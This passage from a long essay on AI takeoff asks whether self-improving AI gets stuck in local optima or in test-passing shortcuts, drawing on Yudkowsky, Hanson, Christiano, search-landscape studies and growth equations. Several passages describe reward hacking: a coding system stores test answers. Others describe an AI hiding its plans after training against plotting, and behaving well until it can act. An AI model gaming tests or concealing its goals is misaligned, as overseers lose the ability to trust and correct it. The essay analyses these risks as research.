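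Wide deployment might not lead to explosive improvement either. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. He also expects continual learning to arrive in stages over several years. Continual learning may not need a great discovery. A reply to him in the newsletter Interconnects predicts that models with longer working memories and more computing power will eventually seem to learn continually, though perhaps without being superintelligent.

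If this is how progress goes, companies will have a strong reason to release their best systems early. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company used internally from February and released to the public in June. Under continual learning, that delay would have meant four months of lost experience, and a rival with a slightly worse model could have used the time to catch up.

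Ord accepts the need for experience but describes it differently. He told Wiblin that an AI could perhaps become superintelligent in a data center and would then resemble the most brilliant graduate in the world, applying for entry-level jobs. It would not know its new company's culture or have the trust that colleagues build up over years. He estimated that it would need another six months to 20 years, depending on the job, before it could perform at a senior level. Part of the dispute is therefore about words, since Reed would not call this graduate a general superintelligence, while Ord would say that it was intelligent enough and lacked only experience.

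### Whether skill carries over

Progress would not stay lopsided if skill at checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. Davidson thinks it could. He told Transformer that if an AI can quickly learn law, Pokémon and how to predict new drugs, it has probably found a general way of learning, and that a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm this. Patel, quoted in the same article, suspects that AI will need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field.

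Human history supports Davidson's view, at least in principle. Byrnes points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. People built the whole subject without proof checkers. They relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with use. He imagines a cynic replying that the fields without a reliable outside test, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no progress in fifty years. Byrnes thinks this is exaggerated but partly true. Discernment seems to work better in some fields than in others, and it may work best in mathematics.

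AI systems may not need perfect judgment either. Byrnes quotes another researcher, Quintin Pope, who argues that a system can teach itself whenever it is better at recognizing good work than at producing it, by making many attempts and training on those it judges best. But if its judgment has a consistent flaw, it will train itself to exploit that flaw, which would again support the view that improvement will be lopsided.

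Evidence from actual models is mixed. According to Byrnes, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, was probably trained on problems with known answers. It also improved on new problems in science and mathematics. Byrnes had heard that such models got no better at poetry, and even slightly worse, but he was unsure of this, and the models are now old.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that even the company's less precise measures, such as success on open-ended tasks, have followed the same upward curve as the rest. On the most open-ended programming work, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, its Claude models succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. The best model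 of November 2025 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64%.

These results count against a sharp division between checkable work and everything else. They don't show that the models are better researchers than the staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the staff had gone wrong. A Claude model was also the judge in both cases, so some of the improvement could be in producing answers that Claude rates highly. That is less likely in the second case, where the judge could see how the session had turned out. Neither figure isolates transfer from checkable to open-ended work, since a model may get better at open-ended work because its developers trained it on that too. To measure transfer directly, researchers could train a model only on mathematics and programming, then test it on something like negotiation and score it by real outcomes.

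An Anthropic experiment shows that transfer can fail even within AI research. The company asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. But the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

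Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. It suggests that AI may lack this kind of judgment for a while and then acquire it, as it did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Explaining jokes is a fair example, since AI learned to do it without a proof checker. But people have published many jokes and discussions of them, and have left far fewer records of how they decided which experiments to abandon.

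## The view that the climb will get past such obstacles

Other writers expect self-improving AI to meet such obstacles and get past them, though they disagree about how fast. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI above a certain level of ability would reach superintelligence in well under a few years. Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up gradually as many groups improve many kinds of AI. If either is right, solutions that only pass the tests may delay self-improvement but will not stop it.

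Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains the difference by comparing AI with a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrive late. Without the late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky expects a *k* well above 1 with quick returns. He attributes to Hanson the view that *k* will be only slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, though he says Hanson has not confirmed this.

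Shortcuts lower *k*, because an improvement that only raises a score leads to no further improvements. Suppose *k* is 2.3, roughly its value in a nuclear explosion. An AI could then waste half its improvements on shortcuts and still have a *k* of 1.15. If *k* starts at 1.1, wasting a tenth of the improvements lowers it to 0.99, and progress dies out. Anyone who expects a gradual climb therefore needs another reason to think shortcuts won't stop it.

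### A slide, an edge and a fall

In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research, commented on a debate Yudkowsky had taken part in, and Yudkowsky replied. Tallinn thought the main disagreement was about the shape of the space of possible minds. As he understood Yudkowsky, this space contains a "pit of generality", and any AI that gets close enough to it will fall in and keep improving. This turns the landscape of hills upside down, because a falling object keeps going unless an obstacle stops it.

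The two men settled on three stages. In the slide, AI becomes more capable because developers give it more computing power and better training. At the edge, it becomes able to improve itself without their help, and the fall follows. Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or even a couple of years, but that the fall would not take years. If a slide lasted much longer, he would wonder why nobody had found a better method and started a new slide.

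To show where the edge might be, he used the mathematician John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person who ever lived. Yudkowsky imagined a von Neumann who could run some of his thoughts at very high speed, read and edit his own source code, and try out changes on copies of himself. He thought it very likely that this von Neumann could turn himself into a superintelligence. The reason given in the 2013 paper is that such a mind could explore computer science further than all earlier AI designers, so if it couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either.

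Von Neumann could avoid many bad changes by comparing each copy with the original before adopting its changes. But he would still need a way to judge the copies. He would soon notice if one became worse at mathematics, but might take much longer to notice if it became worse at choosing which problems to work on. Yudkowsky mentioned a different worry, that von Neumann might hold back for fear of damaging his own goals.

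Yudkowsky was confident of takeoff only for minds well above von Neumann's level. He wrote that he was less sure an AI could take off the further it was below that level. People noticeably less clever than von Neumann might manage it, and so might an AI somewhat below human level if its parts were easier to test separately than a brain's. He would not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI has to get far beyond people before it can take off.

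Yudkowsky therefore accepts that self-improvement may stall at lower levels. In the 2013 paper he expects any self-improving mind either to run out of improvements it can find alone, as Eurisko and every other AI had by then, or to start growing rapidly. He thinks few minds would fall in between. If an AI runs out, people can keep improving it until it gets further, or try a different design. He accepts that a particular AI might need centuries to reach superintelligence, but expects some other project to overtake it long before then.

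Tallinn was not convinced that the edge is sharp. He asked why, if it were, humans stayed there for something like 100,000 years while they slowly built up the knowledge to make AI. Evolution would have favored a superintelligence that made many copies of itself, but never produced one. Yudkowsky suggested that humans may not have got far enough past the edge before the evolutionary pressure ran out, or that inventing AI is what falling looks like from the inside. He also agreed that the long delay was at least "a gentle caution". Tallinn's other example was that game-playing programs took decades to go from weak human play to the best. Yudkowsky thought the strongest argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that the program AlphaGo lost one game in the match it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Both examples suggest that AI may spend a long time near human level, but not that it will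 stay there.

### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence that improvement won't run out is that it didn't run out as apes evolved into humans. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, each step should have taken evolution longer. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He admits that this proves little by itself, because nobody can say exactly how much intelligence each step added.

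His argument from brain size is better. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Human brains grew instead, so both larger brains and better thinking must have continued to bring benefits.

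Yudkowsky thinks that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger to some extent, which would hide the growing difficulty of improving it, but that the mathematics limits how much this can explain. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s*, its chance of spreading through a whole population of size *N* is only about 2*s*, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading, and in a population of 500,000 it needs about 875 generations. Mutations with tiny benefits usually disappear. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller benefit than the one before, evolution would have slowed almost to a stop.

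Evolution is an unusually poor search process because it changes designs a little at a time and cannot plan ahead. Yudkowsky points out that it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, since the intermediate stages are hard to reach by small useful changes. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. If evolution got from apes to humans without getting permanently stuck in a trap, engineers should be able to make the same progress.

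One possible flaw is that people can only study a planet where intelligence did evolve. Perhaps the process nearly always gets stuck and Earth was lucky. Yudkowsky explains the problem with a group of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on a lock that normally takes 100 hours as on one that normally takes ten, so the hard locks will be spread fairly evenly over the five hours. By the same reasoning, the hardest steps in evolution should be spread across Earth's history, and the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are too short to contain one. The argument does much less to rule out a hard step earlier, such as between spiders and lizards. Yudkowsky adds that if many different self-improving AIs got stuck at about the same point, they might have reached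 a step of this kind.

### Survival as a test

Using evolution as evidence about shortcuts has a more serious problem. Evolution kept whatever helped animals survive and reproduce, and the world is much harder to cheat than a benchmark. An animal can't memorize the answers, because it never meets exactly the same predators, weather and rivals twice. Evolution may have got from apes to humans only because its test was so hard to cheat, so a process that selects AI systems by their scores could get stuck where evolution did not.

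Survival is an imperfect test, though. Yudkowsky discusses sexual selection, in which animals compete to be chosen as mates. If everyone wants the partner who seems cleverest, seeming slightly cleverer can bring a large reward, even if it has little other use. He accepts that this weakens his argument somewhat, because an AI gets no such bonus for being slightly better at a scientific problem. But it also means that evolution reached human intelligence with a test that sometimes rewarded appearances.

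A better reply is that human abilities go far beyond anything evolution tested. In comments on another essay in 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, yet those brains could later design nuclear power plants. If AI works the same way, a limited set of good tests could produce abilities well beyond what they test, which would also answer those who expect progress only on checkable tasks. However, Yudkowsky thought that the AI of 2021 mostly learned shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data and did not yet generalize much beyond them.

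In a note to the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes what would change his mind. He imagines a visitor from the future who says that developers took as long to get from the level of *Homo erectus* to human level as they had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished, and would guess that they had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind, in a way that did not carry over to what humans can do. Chess programs had already matched human chess players in this way. Reed's example of an AI that does well on the bar exam but can't practice law is closer to this case than to the smooth path from apes to humans.

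### Many small advances by many groups

The gradual version does not depend on one AI getting past every obstacle. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the future Hanson described in 2008 to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention helped with the next, from gears to steam engines to railroads. Hanson has since argued that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many specialized parts. On this view, there is no single place to improve intelligence, so no single project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. If so, a project stuck on one part would not delay work on the others.

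Some of Hanson's supporting claims look less plausible now. In 2014 he thought software might need centuries to rival human abilities. He also said that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, looks like an exception. But the case for many groups could still hold without either claim.

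In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expects gradual progress. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will have built one that is nearly as good, and it will already be changing the world. Progress that is gradual in this sense is still very fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year.

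Groups can also learn from one another. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* imagines a leading project that discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. The essay is about how long a leader can stay ahead, but by the same figures, a project whose own research produced only shortcuts would still have 90% of its usual supply of new ideas, as long as the public ones were sound.

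Such a project might even catch up quickly, since copying is easier than discovering. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why China's economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%. He also concedes that chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code, which made him take Hanson's view more seriously.

### When every group is stuck together

Having many groups protects against traps only if the groups are different. Suppose ten groups each have a 50% chance of falling into a trap. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten are trapped is less than one in a thousand. If they all use the same training method and the same tests, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and that chance could be close to 50%. Sharing ideas helps a stuck group recover, but it also makes the groups more alike.

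AI researchers have made this kind of mistake before. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about their limits. Neural networks are now the basis of the most capable AI systems, so the plateau was temporary, but it lasted many years. The essay gives only a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, though it calls its estimates very rough.

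The essay also questions one of Christiano's arguments that AI should progress more smoothly than human evolution did. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for skill at technology or science, he argues, so a few simple changes could make their descendants much better at both. AI developers do try to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise steadily. The essay replies that developers leave most of a modern system's design to a training process and may be unable to specify exactly what they want from it. They might, for example, train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over.

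By Christiano's own reasoning, progress is steady on whatever the process selects for, while other abilities can change abruptly or not at all. If developers want usefulness but select for benchmark scores, the scores should rise steadily, but not necessarily usefulness. Christiano accepts that what a single training process favors can change as it runs, but he doesn't think this happens to the field as a whole. The essay answers that the same was once true of other problems with AI goals, yet many researchers expect those problems to get worse as systems become more general.

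One group having a better design may not be enough, because the others have to recognize that it is better. If every company and investor judged the coding systems in the earlier example by their scores on the fixed tasks, the group with the expert programmer would appear to be behind the group with the stored answers. It would need customers, or a different test, to show that its system was better.

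### Noticing that a product does not work

Customers would probably notice quickly in that case, because the system with the stored answers would fail on almost any new job that was too hard for its original programming skills. They would complain or stop paying, which would give the developers a good reason to find out what had gone wrong and write new tests. Some experimental systems also repair their tests as they run.

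Hanson makes a similar argument about a different danger in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He thinks there is much less than a 1% chance that an AI will rapidly become extremely powerful within one project while its goals change radically. One reason is that the owners of a profitable and powerful AI would test and monitor it heavily, and would probably notice such changes. The argument seems stronger for missing abilities, because an AI with dangerous goals might behave well until it had a chance to act on them, while an AI that can't do its job will disappoint people whenever they need the job done.

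AI systems might help fix misleading tests. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks don't resist when someone inserts a rod to slow the reaction, whereas an intelligent agent will look for a way around whatever blocks its goals. An AI whose goal was to build a more capable successor would see a misleading test as an obstacle and try to replace it, but an AI whose only goal was a high score would have no reason to.

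But customers can only complain about failures they notice, and Demski expects some flaws to take years to show. AI that a developer uses only for its own research also has no outside customers, so its mistakes would reach customers only in a finished product, perhaps several rounds of improvement later.

People may also respond badly to the failures they do notice. In his exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky imagined developers who catch an AI openly plotting against them and train it until the plotting stops. They conclude that they have solved the problem, but the AI may only have learned to hide its plans. Training for ability could fail in the same way. If developers find that a coding system has stored answers and penalize it whenever they recognize one, it may learn to disguise the answers instead of learning to program.

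## Whether searches of this kind stay stuck

How long self-improving AI would stay in a trap depends on how common traps are among possible designs and how far away the nearest better design is. Nobody has mapped the space of possible AI designs, but computer scientists have studied simpler searches closely and found that some get stuck almost every time while others hardly ever do.

### When the score leads away from the goal

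In a deceptive landscape, following the score leads the search away from its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube. To get free, you have to push them together, which at first seems to make things worse.

They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm, which copies promising candidates with small random changes, evolved neural networks to steer the robot. In the ordinary version, a network's score depended on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. But the maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot that drove into one scored better than a robot that had started along the correct route.

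Lehman and Stanley compared this with a method they call novelty search, which scores a robot by how far it finishes from the places where earlier robots finished. A robot that stops in a familiar dead end scores low, while one that stops somewhere new scores high, even if it is further from the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to end the search. A third version assigned scores at random.

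| How the program scored robots | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the harder maze, searching by closeness to the goal worked no better than searching by a random number. Even on the easier one, it took about three times as many trials as searching by novelty.

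Novelty search owed much of its success to the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could drive off into empty space and always find somewhere new to stop. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2. AI research is probably more like the open maze, because a system can differ from earlier ones in endless ways without being any better.

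The maze also had a reliable test for success, since a robot either reached the goal or did not. Developers with a faulty test might not recognize a better design if novelty search found one.

### How many local optima there are

Local optima become more common when the parts of a design depend on one another. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) studies this with a model applied to the immune system. A design has *N* parts, each with two possible settings. Each part's contribution depends on its own setting and those of *K* other parts. The model draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of these settings, and the design's score is the average contribution of its parts.

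If *K* is 0, each part has a best setting whatever the others do. The landscape then has one peak, and anyone who keeps climbing will reach it. If every part depends on all the others, changing one part redraws every contribution, so a design's score reveals nothing about its neighbors' scores. Each design has *N* neighbors, and its chance of beating them all is 1/(*N* + 1). Since there are 2^*N* designs, the expected number of local optima is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1), or about 3,900 for a design with 16 parts. Kauffman and Weinberger counted the local optima in simulated landscapes of that size:

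| Other parts that each part depends on (*K*) | Average number of local optima |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 184 |
| 8 | 1,109 |
| 15 | 4,370 |

They could not explain why the last count was higher than the formula predicts.

Getting stuck matters less if the peaks are high. In designs with 96 parts and a *K* of 2, climbs ended at an average score of 0.71. When every part depended on all the others, they ended at 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 of a typical random design. Kauffman and Weinberger call this decline a "complexity catastrophe" because it gets worse as designs grow. With a *K* of 2, climbs ended at about 0.7 whether the design had 8 parts or 96. A large system can therefore keep improving in small steps if its parts are fairly independent. Eurisko fits this pattern, since its heuristics started to improve only after Lenat split them into small pieces.

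Real AI designs seem to be much less rugged than random ones. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, examined 15,625 neural networks for recognizing small pictures. The networks differ in six connections, each with five options, so every network has 24 neighbors. Other researchers had already trained each network three times, and the results varied slightly because training involves chance. White and colleagues started a climb from every network and recorded where it ended.

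| Score used | Local optima | Climbs that reached the best network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over several runs made them more accurate, and more than half of the local optima in the ordinary one-run landscape disappeared. Developers can therefore remove some local optima by testing more carefully. Averaging would not remove a degenerate solution, however, because a system with stored answers scores well on every run.

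Hill-climbing searches that don't find the best design often end at one that is nearly as good. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that a simple hill-climbing search from a random network design had a 50% chance of ending at a local optimum with an accuracy above 94.3%. The search took about three steps on average.

Those climbs were limited to a short list of options, but a language model that writes new algorithms has far more freedom. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped searches of this kind on six tasks, such as planning delivery routes. They found many local optima, but on most of the route-planning and packing tasks these had similar scores, so it hardly mattered which one the search reached. Finding a formula for bacterial growth was much harder. Small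 changes to a formula often had large effects, and 98% of the candidates were far from the best.

Liu and colleagues counted two algorithms as neighbors if a model had written one when given the other. The landscape therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and its shape varied between models. A more capable model might reach in one step a design that took an older model twenty steps, or might not get stuck where the older model did. The models in this study, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, are now several generations old.

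### Ways out in many dimensions

Training a neural network is a smoother kind of search. It adjusts a huge number of internal values, called weights, by tiny amounts to reduce the network's error. If we picture the error as height, training moves downhill and slows almost to a halt wherever the ground is flat. A flat point is a local minimum if the ground rises in every direction, and the search is stuck there. If the ground falls in even one direction, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and the search can escape.

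If each direction is equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the rest, a flat point with two directions has a one in four chance of being a local minimum. With ten directions the chance is about one in a thousand, and with 100 it is less than one in a million trillion trillion. The directions in a real network are not independent, but *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) cites results from physics that lead to a similar conclusion. In random smooth landscapes with many dimensions, flat points with a high error are almost always saddles, and nearly all local minima have an error close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern at flat points in small networks trained on pictures.

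Saddle points can still slow training for a long time. The loss surface around them is often nearly flat, so training may appear to have reached a minimum when it is only on a plateau. Dauphin and colleagues designed a training method that leaves such places faster.

This result is reassuring about training, but it doesn't extend to all of AI research, because it depends on the landscape being smooth, and replacing one training method or chip design with another is a jump. In Kauffman and Weinberger's model, extra dimensions help much less when every part depends on all the others. Going from 16 parts to 100 lowers the chance that a given design is a local optimum only from 1 in 17 to 1 in 101, while the number of designs grows exponentially.

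The result is also about error on the training test, and a degenerate solution can have zero error on that test. The coding system with 100 stored answers, for instance, is a global optimum of a bad test, so no direction leads to a better score.

### A search whose reach grows

The landscape might matter less if the searcher kept getting better at searching. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, the simulation posted on the forum LessWrong, explores this possibility. Its landscape is a grid of up to 43 million points in one to eight dimensions. Each point represents an algorithm, and its height represents that algorithm's intelligence. A program for drawing artificial mountains sets the heights, so neighboring points tend to have similar heights.

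In each round, the algorithm takes one step uphill if it can. Then it examines every point in a box around its position and moves to the highest one. The size of the box depends on the algorithm's intelligence multiplied by its computing resources, and doubling either one roughly quadruples the number of points it can examine. An algorithm on a small peak stays there until its box is large enough to include a higher point.

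The author ran the simulation once in each of 14 landscapes. In nine of them, the algorithm made at least one sudden jump after the first round. One jump made it about 16 times as intelligent, and its larger box then covered far more of the landscape.

Escape is partly built into the simulation, because resources grow by 0.1% a round even if the algorithm discovers nothing. Over 2,048 rounds they grow almost eightfold, which enlarges the box about sixtyfold. With enough rounds, the algorithm would certainly leave every peak except the highest. But the box widens much more slowly when there are more dimensions. In two dimensions, growing resources alone double its width in about 700 rounds. In eight dimensions this takes about 2,800 rounds, longer than the simulation lasts. Real AI systems can vary in far more than eight ways.

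The author lists many other weaknesses, including that real algorithms are not arranged on a grid and that a capable AI would search more cleverly. The algorithm also always correctly identifies whether a design is better, so the simulation can only show an escape from ordinary local optima. A commenter gave ImageNet, a picture-recognition benchmark, as a real case of a misleading test, because the best programs had learned to give the right answers on it, which is not the same as recognizing objects in the world.

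The simulation also assumes that examining a million designs takes no longer than examining ten. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated search with the opposite assumption. Each problem requires a fixed number of successful tests, and each test takes a fixed time. Greater intelligence helps an agent choose what to test but can't reduce the number of tests required. If a problem needs ten tests in a row and each takes three months, no agent can solve it in less than two and a half years. This is probably too strict, since the model doesn't allow one test to reveal the answer to another.

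### How long an escape might take

How long a search stays stuck can depend heavily on how many independent attempts it makes. Suppose a self-improving process is stuck, each round takes three months, and each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a way out. With one attempt per round, the expected wait is 1/0.02, or 50 rounds, which is 12.5 years. With 100 independent attempts per round, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of escape is about 87% per round and the expected wait falls to about three and a half months.

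An AI company can easily run 100 copies of a model, but how much that helps a stuck search depends on what the "2%" means. If each copy has a one in fifty chance of thinking of the right idea, 100 copies help as much as the calculation suggests. But the 2% could instead be the chance that this model is able to think of the idea at all. Then either every copy can find it or none can, so 100 copies may do no better than one. More rounds wouldn't help either, until the company changed the model or gave it new information.

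The calculation also assumes that the process keeps the better design after finding it. If that design scores lower on the test, as in the coding example, the chance of escape is zero no matter how many copies are searching.

### How alike the copies' ideas are

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. If they receive the same instructions, their answers differ only because of random sampling. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the effect on rough numerical estimates. In three of four sets of questions, the errors in two answers from the same small model had a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. For two different models, it was about 0.6. Averaging answers from more copies removed the random errors, which were independent, but not the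 shared error.

Estimates are a harsh comparison, because averaging them helps only if their errors cancel out, while a stuck search can get moving again if just one copy has a good idea. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested ideas directly in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They gave 12 leading models papers on materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that extended the work. They then measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning to calculate how many distinct ones each set was worth. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model were worth 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models were worth 3.6. On the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

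Putting the materials figures into the invented example gives a rough idea of what this similarity could cost:

| Attempts per round | Chance of escape per round | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12.5 years |
| 10 from one model, worth 2.9 | 6% | 4.4 years |
| 10 from ten models, worth 3.6 | 7% | 3.6 years |
| 10 independent | 18% | 1.4 years |
| 100 independent | 87% | 3.5 months |

These waits may be overestimated, because the measure may exaggerate how alike the ideas are. Bisht and colleagues took their method of comparing answers from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that when a model answered the same open-ended question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that two answers to one question will share a topic and vocabulary even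 if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs they had identified as different ideas also scored above 0.8. The shared topic and vocabulary explain some of the similarity but not all of it, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also gave dozens of rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. For a search that needs only one good idea, the rare answers matter more than the average. Developers can try to draw out more of them by changing the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made answers more varied. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) describes a way to coordinate the random choices of many copies so that they repeat one another less. Each answer is still one that the model could have given without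 coordination, so the method can bring out a rare idea sooner but can't supply one that the model would never have.

Variety can also shrink as a search goes on. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a language model repeatedly edits the code for training or prompting a small AI model and keeps the edits that raise a score. Over 500 rounds, the number of different kinds of change the language model proposed fell by 50% to 70%, although the edits looked as varied as before. By round 300, the gains on the loop's own test were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on separate tests of similar skills.

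For comparison, He and colleagues ran a version that picked edits at random from a list the model had written in the first round. This version raised the loop's own score only about half as much as the full loop did, but its gains on the separate tests were roughly 80% to 98% as large. As in the harder maze, following the score brought little real benefit over choosing at random.

Making the model's word choices more random barely helped. Two simple rules worked much better: favor kinds of change that the loop had neglected, and reject any proposal too similar to the last 200 accepted ones. These rules raised the share of the gain that carried over to the separate tests from 44% to 71%. The experiments used small models and five-minute training runs, so they don't show how quickly a leading company's research would narrow. But the problem persisted when He and colleagues extended one run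 to 1,000 rounds.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes similar behavior in a single long project, where an agent kept making small improvements to its current best design and avoided risks after failures. The paper suggests requiring the agent to try something completely new every few rounds, even if it expects the attempt to fail.

Some models keep producing varied ideas better than others. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) tested four models on financial research, in 28 runs. By round six, DeepSeek's v4.1-flash was proposing an average of six hypotheses per round, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was still proposing about 15. Runs with more varied ideas tended to score higher, with a correlation of -0.43 between the similarity of ideas and the score. This doesn't prove that variety caused the better results, because a stronger model may have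 ideas that are both more varied and better.

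## How growth equations represent a halt

Most takeoff models treat an AI's capability as a single number and use an equation for how fast that number grows. Because they do not simulate a search through designs, they have no local optima where the search could get stuck. They can represent a stall only if the equation allows the growth rate to fall to zero or close to it.

### Recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as:

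rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and AI systems put into making an AI more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into progress.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to depend on the method. Improving human intelligence through diet and public health brings steeply diminishing returns, so recalcitrance rises. For AI it might be very low, for instance if developers need only one last insight or can buy much more hardware. He also expects optimization power to climb quickly after "crossover", when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself.

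The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff requires that recalcitrance not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) works out what happens if it does. If an AI's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, an AI ten times as intelligent does ten times as much work on improvements that are ten times as hard, so intelligence rises by about the same amount every year.

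Benthall also argues that recalcitrance becomes infinite at certain limits. No system can draw more accurate conclusions than its evidence allows, or compute faster than its hardware allows. To improve past those points, it needs more hardware or better data. These limits are real, but they could be far above human ability.

A trap also makes recalcitrance infinite, but only for small changes. Degenerate solutions are harder to fit into the ratio. The coding system that stored its answers kept raising its test scores easily, so anyone judging by those scores would have thought recalcitrance was low.

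### Jones's equation

Bostrom did not say how to measure either quantity. Recent takeoff models mostly use a more precise equation from the economist Charles Jones. Many earlier theories implied that economic growth should speed up as countries employed more researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that this had not happened in the industrialized countries and changed the theory to fit. Ord writes the central equation as:

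rate of change of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. *λ* accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 2^*λ*, and *λ* is at most 1 in Ord's version. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

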